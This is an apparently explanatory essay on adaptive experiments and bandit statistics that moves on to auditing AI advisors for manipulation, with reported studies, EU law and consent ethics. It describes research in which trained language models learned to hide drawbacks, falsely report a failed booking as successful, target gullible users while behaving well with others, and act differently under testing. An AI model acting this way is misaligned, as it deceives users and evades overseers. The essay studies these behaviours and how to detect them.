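Suppose the company has two wordings of its blood-pressure message. After the short one, 30% of users book a check, and after the long one, 25% do. The company doesn't know these rates, and it contacts 10,000 users one after another.

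The simplest method, *epsilon-greedy*, usually sends the wording with the better record so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one of the two at random. If ε is 10%, then once the short wording leads, the long one goes to only 5% of users, or about 500, because half of the random picks are the long wording.

*Thompson sampling* sends each wording with the probability that it is the better one, given the results so far. For each wording, the system keeps a distribution of plausible booking rates. It draws one rate from each distribution and sends the wording with the higher draw. If 30 of 100 users booked after the short wording and 25 of another 100 after the long one, the system sends the long wording about 21% of the time. With the same rates after 1,000 users each, it does so about 0.6% of the time.

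In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) simulated a form of Thompson sampling that chose among three options 100,000 times. When the options differed a lot, it chose the worst one only about 50 times.

Fifty records are enough to show that an option is much worse than the best one, but not to answer most other questions about it. If a regulator later asks how many people would have booked after the long wording, the estimate will have a margin of error of 12 percentage points. If a tenth of users are over 70, only about five records show how they responded. Most of the records also come from the beginning, so they can't show whether responses have changed since.

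### The price of keeping every option alive

The company can prevent this by setting a minimum probability for each wording. It loses 0.05 bookings on average for each user who gets the long wording, because the booking rates differ by five percentage points.

| Minimum share for the long wording | Users who get it (of 10,000) | Bookings lost | Margin of error for its booking rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
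| 1% | 100 | 5 | ±8.5 |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | ±3.8 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 100 | ±1.9 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | ±1.2 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many users and so loses four times as many bookings. No algorithm can avoid this trade-off entirely. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, credit Simchi-Levi and Wang with working out in 2023 how far an algorithm can reduce regret before its estimates of the effects must get worse.

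The minimum probability can also shrink over time. If the long wording's minimum for the t-th user is 1 ÷ (2√t), about 100 of the first 10,000 users get it, and about 1,000 of the first million. Data on the long wording keep accumulating even though the share of users who get it falls from 1% to 0.1%.

As with other experiments, a company should set a minimum only for advice that is safe to try.

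### Why plain averages come out too low

Even with enough records, an analyst can't simply average them. Suppose two wordings, A and B, both lead to a booking exactly half the time. The first user gets A, the second gets B, and the third gets whichever did better, or A if they tied. Four results are equally likely after two users:

| User 1 (A) | User 2 (B) | User 3 gets | A's average after three users, as expected |
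|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Books | A | 75% |
| Books | Doesn't | A | 75% |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | A | 25% |
| Doesn't | Books | B | 0% |

The mean of the last column is 43.75%, about six points below the truth. When A starts well, it gets another user, who on average moves its record back towards 50%. When A starts badly and B does well, A gets no more users, and its record stays at zero. B's average is too low by the same amount.

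This example comes from *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017), which proves that the same thing happens with epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and many other methods. The average is too low for every option, including the best one, whenever an option's own results affect how often the system picks it.

Wang and colleagues calculated the size of this bias for *upper confidence bound* algorithms, which choose the option with the highest plausible reward. The bias matters most when two options tie for best, because it is then about as large as the ordinary margin of error. Relative to that margin, it shrinks by only about 30% as the number of users grows from 1,000 to a million. More exploration reduces the bias faster but raises regret.

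Importance weights remove the bias if the company logs each propensity at the time, but they can produce errors that don't follow the bell curve the usual 95% interval assumes. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with two equally good options. Each has a propensity of 0.5 for the first half of the experiment. For the second half, the option that looks better gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. An option with a lucky start then has second-half weights of about 1.1 and a precise estimate, while one with an unlucky start has weights of 10 and an erratic estimate. Over many repetitions, the errors are a mixture of these two patterns.

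### Intervals that remain valid

Hadad and colleagues' remedy starts from the doubly robust estimate, which is an average of one score per record, and gives the scores unequal weight. (These weights come on top of the importance weights.) In their example, a score from the first half has a variance proportional to 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. For the unlucky option, a score from the second half has a variance proportional to 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The simplest version of the method weights each score by the square root of its propensity, which gives 0.71 and 0.32. The squared weight times the variance is then the same for every record:

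0.5 × 2 = 0.1 × 10 = 1

Each record now contributes equally to the noise, whether the option started well or badly, and the usual interval becomes approximately valid in large samples. In this example, the standard error for the unlucky option also falls by about 20%.

The method has a small bias, which disappears as the data grow, and it requires that propensities not fall too quickly. Algorithms that minimize regret violate this requirement, so the company needs a minimum probability like the ones above. In the simulations, the intervals had roughly the right coverage even when the worst option came up only about 50 times.

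When an advisor takes users' contexts into account, the same advice can become common for some users and almost disappear for others. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (Zhan, Hadad and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets the extra weights depend on the context too. On most of 86 public datasets, adaptive weighting had a smaller typical error than the ordinary doubly robust estimate, often by half. Weights that depended on context were more accurate than those that ignored it. But in a simulation where no option was better than another, only the weights that ignored context gave intervals with the right coverage.

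All these intervals assume that the company decided in advance how many users to include. In practice, people check the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear, which causes false findings even in an ordinary experiment. Suppose two wordings are equally good, and the company compares them after every 1,000 users, up to 10,000. If it stops as soon as a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, it will announce a difference that doesn't exist about 19% of the time, not 5%.

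A *confidence sequence* solves this by providing a new interval after every user, with a 95% probability that *all* the intervals contain the true value. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, constructed such sequences for estimating a target rule while the logging rule is still learning. A company could check the estimate daily and switch to the target rule as soon as the interval shows it to be better. At any given time, the interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval would be.

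These intervals can still be useful when some advice is rarely given. Waudby-Smith and colleagues imagine a trial that gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. The largest possible weight is 1,000, but nearly all treated patients have a weight of 5. The width of their intervals depends on how much the weighted outcomes vary, not on the largest possible weight.

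None of these weighting methods works with upper confidence bound algorithms, because those algorithms never choose at random. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) adds that LinUCB, a popular algorithm of this type, may never settle on a stable rule if its model of users' responses is wrong, which can invalidate later analysis. A company that expects to have questions about its advisor later should therefore choose an algorithm that randomises.

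### Buying the missing data

If the log has too few records of some advice, the company may be able to collect more from a system that still gives it. Suppose the current system sends the long wording to 5% of users, while an older version sends it to half. Following up a user costs £1 with the current system and £4 with the old one, which needs supervision. £100 therefore buys 100 records from the current system, about 5 of them with the long wording, or 25 from the old one, about 12 of them with the long wording. The old system is better value for estimating "always send the long wording", but the current system is much better for "always send the short wording", because it provides about 95 relevant records compared with about 12 from the old one.

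Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, automate this choice for a company with several target rules. After each purchase, their method estimates the variance for every target rule, then buys the next record from the source that would reduce the largest variance most per pound spent. The method doesn't depend on a particular final budget, so the data are still well chosen if the money runs out early.

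In three simulated settings with the largest budget, the error for the worst-estimated rule was 15–21% lower than with equal spending on each source, and 42–51% lower than with only the cheapest source. That error was within about 2% of the error for a plan that used the true variances from the start. Biswas and Zhu also tested the method with the characteristics of 2,139 patients from an HIV trial, where it beat three simpler strategies by 11–18%. They invented the prices and data sources for that test and generated the outcomes from a fitted model, so the gains in a real company could be quite different. The method also can't help if no available system ever gives the advice being studied.

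### When changing the user earns the reward

So far, we have assumed that the booking rates are fixed and that the system is trying to learn them. But advice can change how people respond later, so a system can earn more reward by changing its users.

Suppose someone clicks on 40% of the cooking videos she sees and 30% of the political ones, but after seeing 50 political videos she would click on 60% of any later ones. Over 200 videos, a recommender that shows only cooking gets 80 clicks, and one that shows only politics gets 50 × 30% + 150 × 60% = 105. A system that maximises the next click would therefore always show her cooking, but one that maximises total clicks has an incentive to change what she likes by showing her politics.

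Micah Carroll and others demonstrated incentives of this kind in recommender systems in 2022. They proposed predicting how a new recommender would shift people's preferences before anyone uses it, and penalising it if those preferences would end up far from what they would have been anyway. That requires estimating how the same people's preferences would have developed without the recommender.

Language models can learn to influence users too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to do it. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing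 it, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

In a therapy setting, the researchers made 2% of the users gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two with such users, so an overseer could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

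The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues simulated the users and built in some of the incentives. Simulated users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, which the researchers call unrealistic. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

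A more recent study found that the result depends on what the model can infer about its users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained another small model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other Reddit users had judged half of the writers to be at fault.

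The original model sided with 34% of the writers who were at fault. That figure rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points that Zhang and colleagues added to the share of approval-seekers in training, and didn't rise when there were none. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection, since endorsement rose by 11 points for writers at fault who asked for it and by 13 for those who didn't. The model still distinguished writers who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it sided with both groups more readily.

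When the model could see the simulated users' goals during training, it instead targeted users who wanted approval, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It sided with at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault. So hiding users' traits from an advisor may prevent targeting, but the influence can spread to people who never wanted it.

Some evidence comes from real products. *Position* (2026) notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models overly flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that such problems come from giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Replacing users' ratings with an AI grader isn't necessarily safer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that training can also increase agreement when the grader's instructions treat validation or avoiding conflict as signs of supportiveness.

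### Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody reads

One way to remove the incentive is to make sure that the reward never depends on an answer somebody has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an *oracle*, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. With a small probability, chosen at random, nobody sees the oracle's answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the answer for accuracy. On all other occasions people read the answer, and the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens. In symbols,

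reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. With a suitable score S, such as minus the squared error, the best answer is the average outcome when nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a *counterfactual oracle*.

In their example, an oracle forecasts a company's profit, and the forecast influences investors and customers. If people read the forecast, the profit is 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose the company would have made 6 without a forecast. If the oracle predicts 6 and people read the forecast, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

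An ordinary oracle, which is rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts, would therefore score badly if it answered 6. It would also be wrong if it answered 7.8, because the profit would then rise to 8.9. The only accurate answer is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That answer would earn a perfect score, even though the forecast itself had added 4.5 to the profit.

Some questions have more than one self-fulfilling answer. If a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there. Either forecast would then be accurate, so a reward for accuracy does not favor the harmless one.

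The counterfactual oracle answers 6. When its answer is hidden, a higher number would make it less accurate. When people read the answer, it gets no reward whatever number it gives, so it gains nothing from influencing them.

The published forecast will then be wrong by 1.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero when forecasts were hidden but not when people read them. Because forecasts are hidden at random, an overseer can estimate the effect of publishing them from the difference in average profit between published and hidden cases.

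A warning is useful when it forecasts what would happen if nobody read it. Suppose a patient has a 40% risk of hospitalization if nobody warns her and a 10% risk if she hears that it is 40%. The useful answer is 40%, even though telling her so makes it false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about forecasts of future risks, which people want to turn into "self-negating prophecies".

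The design requires an oracle that cannot manipulate the automatic scoring. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so if 1% are hidden, it learns from only 100 of every 10,000 questions. When an answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question. If people read the second oracle's answer, it could influence the outcome, and the first oracle would be forecasting what happens after they read it.

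Advice is different, because its value usually lies in people following it. Suppose the health assistant writes "see a doctor", but the user never receives the answer. The assistant's answer then can't affect whether she books an appointment. In the first example, 50% of users would book without any advice, so "see a doctor" and "wait" would earn the same average reward, and the system couldn't learn which is better.

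The company could instead ask for a forecast, such as how likely this user is to book if she hears "see a doctor". Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Likewise, somebody would have to give the user that advice without showing her the forecast. The forecaster would have no incentive to influence anyone, but the company would have to experiment with its advice again. If it then always chose the advice with the highest forecast booking rate, it would again be selecting advice for its influence.

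For answers that people must act on, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest limiting the oracle to a short list that its designers consider safe. If the question is which research project to fund, they would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. A company could similarly let its assistant choose from a list of approved replies and compare its choice with a random reply from the list. This limits what the assistant can say to users, but a reward based on bookings would still favour the most persuasive reply on the list.

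## Auditing an influential advisor

Rewarding an assistant for bookings can make it more persuasive even if nobody at the company intends this. A regulator, an outside auditor or the company's own safety team should therefore check how the assistant changes its users' decisions. The check should start before the launch, because once everyone has the assistant, it is too late to record how people behave without it.

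### What to check and record

Nobody can measure an advisor's influence in general, so the auditor should begin by naming a few important decisions, such as whether to see a doctor, stop taking a medicine, move savings or leave a partner. For each decision, the audit plan should specify which users it concerns, which kinds of advice to compare and which records will show what people did.

Results for one decision are a poor guide to others, and auditors should also be slow to generalise from one country. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine randomised studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in three countries. The model was most effective at changing choices about investments and least effective with health supplements. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in the UK or the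 US.

The company also has to keep a log that an outsider could use. The log should record the propensity of each piece of advice or, for free text, a second reply to the same input, not shown to the user. It should also identify everything that shaped the reply, including the model version, the standing instructions, the safety filters and any memory of earlier chats. If the version is missing and one model raises the booking rate by six points while its replacement lowers it by six, an analyst who pools their records may find no overall effect.

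### A permanent hold-out

Most companies end an experiment once they have chosen a version. With a permanent hold-out, a company keeps withholding the advice, or recent changes to it, from a small random group, such as 1% of users.

Testing many small changes together can reveal their cumulative effect. Suppose half of all users follow the assistant's advice, and the company makes 20 changes in a year that each raise this share by 0.3 percentage points. Detecting one such change takes about 436,000 people per arm, so most tests would miss it. Together the changes add six points, which a comparison with about 1,100 people per arm would detect.

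The effect the company measures depends on what it gives the hold-out group. If these users get no assistant, the comparison measures the effect of the whole product when people can still use a rival assistant. If they keep last year's version, it measures the effect of the year's changes. If they get the current version without memory of earlier chats, it measures the effect of that memory.

A hold-out can also reveal effects that reverse over time. In Facebook's experiment with clickbait, a short test would have made the worse version look better.

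Hold-outs are hard to maintain. Some people open a second account or borrow a friend's to use the newer model. The old model may have faults that the company has since fixed, and the company can't ethically leave a dangerous model in place just for a comparison. It can replace a quarter of the group each year, so nobody stays in it for more than four years, but then it can't measure effects that take longer to appear.

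### How many people rare harms require

If 3,000 people use an assistant and none is seriously harmed, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance that none of the 3,000 is seriously harmed is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. In general, if none of n users is seriously harmed, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n.

For a popular advisor, that limit isn't very reassuring. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 230 million people who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. A harm to 1 in 1,000 of them would affect 230,000 people.

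Most serious harms also happen to some people whatever advice they get, so the auditor has to compare two rates. The formula for 80% power gives these numbers when one version of the advice doubles the rate of harm:

| Rate with one version | Rate with the other | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
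| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million |

In the third row, the auditor would expect about 47 cases of harm in one arm and 24 in the other, so the result depends on about 71 of the 470,000 participants.

A permanent hold-out can be smaller than this. If millions of other users get the advice, their rate of harm is known almost exactly, so only the hold-out's rate is uncertain. About 130,000 people in the hold-out would then be enough to tell a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000.

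Knowing where the harm occurs also reduces the number of people the experiment needs. Suppose the harm falls entirely on the 1% of users who mention warning signs such as chest pain. Among them, the rates are 1 in 100 and 2 in 100, so 2,300 people per arm are enough. The company would still need about 460,000 users to find them, but it would experiment on only 4,600. Withholding good advice from these users would be least acceptable, so the experiment should compare two versions that doctors consider safe.

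Reading conversations at random is similarly inefficient. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000 of Claude's conversations, so a reader who sampled 3,000 would find about three at most.

### Fixing the analysis and involving outsiders

If an analyst tests 20 independent outcomes that the advice doesn't affect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. A company can also pick whichever outcome makes its product look harmless. The auditor should therefore publish the main outcome, the groups to compare and the stopping date before anyone sees the data.

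The plan should also state how large an effect would be unacceptable. Otherwise a company can run a small trial and present "no significant effect" as a sign of safety. Suppose the limit is a two-point rise in the share of people who stop taking a medicine. If the estimate is two points with an interval from −1 to 5, the effect isn't significant, but the assistant hasn't passed, because the rise could be above the limit. It would pass with an interval from −1 to 1.

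One reason to let outsiders repeat the analysis is that even careful teams make mistakes. Akbulut and colleagues corrected some of their published results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. If the records are too private to release, outsiders can run their programs on the company's computers under supervision.

Outsiders can also collect their own data, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its trial of personal advice. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that monitors a person's ordinary chatbot conversations and uses another company's model to flag problems such as flattery or overconfidence. Over two weeks, nearly all of the 45 users became more aware of possible harms. Their behaviour did not clearly change, though the study was too small to detect a modest effect. Researchers could use such an extension to randomise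 what consenting users see, without asking the chatbot company for access to its logs.

However, volunteers who install an extension may be unusually wary of AI, and outsiders can't randomise the model's hidden instructions. It would be better if outsiders wrote the plan, the company ran the experiment on its own users, and the outsiders analysed the results.

### Randomised studies of manipulation

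Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in total. Each person gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For about half of these people, the researchers also instructed Gemini to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the others, they instructed it not to deceive.

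Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the instructions called for one, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in their effect on what people believed or did. In the finance studies, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing views, but it didn't significantly change how many switched sides or staked money. It made more people switch sides only in the health studies. An auditor who only counted manipulative phrases would therefore estimate the model's influence poorly.

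The model also appealed to fear and guilt more often with people who didn't change their minds. This doesn't show that such appeals backfire, because nobody randomised them within conversations, and the model may have used them because people were already resisting.

In these large studies, the cards also argued for one side, so the comparison measures what a persuasive chatbot adds to one-sided reading rather than its effect compared with no advice. Because the model had instructions to persuade, the results show that it can persuade people but not how often it persuades ordinary users.

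*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, with 1,604 people in total, of how AI replies affect people in a personal conflict. People were less willing to repair the relationship when the AI affirmed what they had done than when it did not. Neither study had a group without AI advice, so the results don't show how either kind of reply compares with none.

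In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chat.

The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did. This effect was weaker with the more sycophantic version, but that version didn't push people significantly further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions beforehand, and 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive choices apart.

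Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. That may not hold in a quarrel with a spouse, where people care more about being right than they do in an economics experiment. But the result is a good reason not to infer an advisor's effect from its tone.

### Influence and manipulation

Even an unbiased estimate that an assistant raises bookings by 30 points wouldn't show that the assistant did anything wrong, because good advice changes decisions too. In the Sichuan hospital trial, for example, Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the changes in prescriptions and testing left patients better off overall.

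The auditor needs a standard for what counts as bad influence. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *rational persuasion*, which gives people facts and reasons to weigh, from *manipulation*, which bypasses or undermines their ability to reason. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even if it leads them to a good decision. Sharma and colleagues offer another standard, disempowerment, which concerns the result rather than the method. Someone who stops navigating by the stars because she has GPS has changed her behaviour and lost a skill, but they wouldn't count her as disempowered, because she can still act on her own values.

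Both standards are hard to apply to a single conversation, but an experiment might help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent that tried to manipulate their beliefs. Those who saw its tactics pointed out during the conversation moved 3.3 points towards its goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who did not. If an advisor's influence mostly disappears when people can see how it works, that is some evidence of manipulation.

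The test needs a control, because a warning might also make people distrust sound advice. An auditor should attach similar warnings to honest replies and check whether the replies' effect shrinks just as much.

### Protecting or targeting suggestible users

An average effect can be tiny even when an advisor strongly influences a few people. Suppose 30% of users would normally make a risky investment, and a chatbot raises that rate to 70% among the most suggestible 2% while leaving everyone else unchanged. The overall rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which takes about 52,000 people per arm to detect. Among the suggestible users alone, about 20 per arm would be enough.

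Uplift scores that identified those users would therefore be very useful to an auditor. The company could also use the scores to give suggestible people more cautious replies or encourage them to get a second opinion. But it could also use them to decide whom to pressure. A system that learns from users' ratings can find such people without anyone asking it to, as the simulated therapy chatbot did.

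Banning the scores would make this kind of targeting harder to detect. A better safeguard is to restrict who can use them and to check what high-scoring users receive. If those users get more sales pitches or more urgent messages than other users with the same needs, the company should have to explain why. The auditor should also test the scores on a new randomised sample before relying on them.

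### When nearly everyone uses the same advisor

People in a hold-out still live among people who use the assistant. Suppose 50% of people with a certain symptom would see a doctor if the assistant didn't exist. After it becomes popular, 64% of its users go, and so do 54% of the hold-out, who have heard the same advice from friends. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 10 percentage points, but the assistant has raised the rate among its users by 14. If its users instead took all the free appointments, fewer people in the hold-out would go, and the comparison would overstate the effect.

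A company can reduce this problem by launching the assistant in randomly chosen towns first, but this takes far more people. If 40 towns have 10,000 users each and 1% of the variation in booking comes from differences between towns, the 400,000 users provide only as much information as about 4,000 independent ones. People also read national news and have friends in other towns, so the towns still waiting for the assistant aren't completely isolated from those that have it.

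Once everyone uses the assistant, the auditor can still compare how people act under different versions of it, but not how they act with and without it. Records from before the launch help a little, although much else will have changed since then.

### Why staged tests can mislead

An advisor may also behave differently when auditors test it than when people use it. A company could arrange this deliberately, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests. It could also happen unintentionally, because language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

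Even an ordinary difference between testers and users can change how a model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the people in their policy study with simulated participants, the model used manipulative techniques more often. They think this happened because simulated participants converse differently from real people.

Randomising within real use avoids many of the problems with staged tests. The conversations are real, and the model can't detect which ones the auditor will analyse, as long as software outside the model makes the assignment and nothing in the model's input reveals it. Staged tests are still useful for dangerous situations, where the auditor wants to find bad replies before they reach real people.

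### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if the technique leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it doesn't mention suggestibility in general.

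The condition about what someone would otherwise have decided is a claim about a potential decision. A trial can establish this condition for a group, but for one person a trial usually gives only a range of probabilities, such as the 60% to 100% chance that the advice changed what the woman with stomach pain did.

A law that took effect in July 2026 amended the EU AI Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. It didn't postpone the ban on manipulation. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* lists no formal enforcement of the Act's bans as of April 2026.

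The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't require a randomised hold-out. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act and the code both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Developers can't test for those outcomes directly before a launch, because causing significant harm in an experiment would be unethical.

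The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to users' physical and mental well-being, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The maximum fine for a breach is 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and these duties will apply to it from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) caution in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties clearly cover ChatGPT's search function but may not cover ordinary chat, which is how most people use it. Advice about a stomach ache, for example, could fall outside them.

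Researchers can ask for the results of a company's experiments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) lists A/B tests among the data they may request, and commercial interests aren't automatic grounds for refusal. The national regulator normally has 80 working days to decide whether to pass a request on to the company, which may have replaced the model by then. A company that never ran an experiment can also reply that the data don't exist.

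Few researchers have obtained such data. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using its access to study Google's AI summaries. But Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference in September 2026 that regulators hadn't yet approved any request for non-public data. The two accounts conflict, and neither suggests that outsiders can routinely check an advisor's influence.

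### Whether users must consent

In April 2025, the moderators of the Reddit forum Change My View revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had experimented on its members without telling them. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments to see whether they changed people's minds. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some, a model had first guessed the reader's age, gender and politics from that person's earlier posts.

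The forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, that they had checked every comment before posting it, and that society needed to know how persuasive such comments could be. In a draft, they reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. After the protests, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

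Many members objected that nobody had asked for their consent. They had come to argue with people, and the researchers had lied to them about whom they were talking to. They also had no chance to withdraw, and someone who had confided in the supposed rape survivor could reasonably feel betrayed.

Defenders of experiments reply that giving people untested advice is also an experiment, but nobody learns from it. Companies regularly give millions of people a new model without asking them or knowing how it will affect their decisions. If it is acceptable for a company to give either of two versions to everyone, it is hard to see why giving each version to half of its users and comparing the results would be worse.

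This is a good argument for randomising between two acceptable versions of an assistant, but it doesn't justify the Zurich experiment. Nobody would have posted those comments without the researchers, so the experiment exposed the members to a risk they wouldn't otherwise have faced. The argument also doesn't cover a hold-out that denies people advice already known to be good for them.

People can consent to a study and still be deceived in it. Akbulut and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part, but the supplements, investment funds and charities were all invented. An ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and at the end participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to take a quiz on it.

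A company could tell users when they sign up that it randomises some advice, and let them opt out. Asking for consent before every randomised reply would be impractical, and a notice at that moment might change how the user responds. If 10% opted out, the results would describe only the other 90%, but the comparison between the two arms would still be fair. The company should never randomise whether it tells someone with signs of an emergency that they need help, and an independent board should be able to stop the experiment if one version turns out to be harmful.
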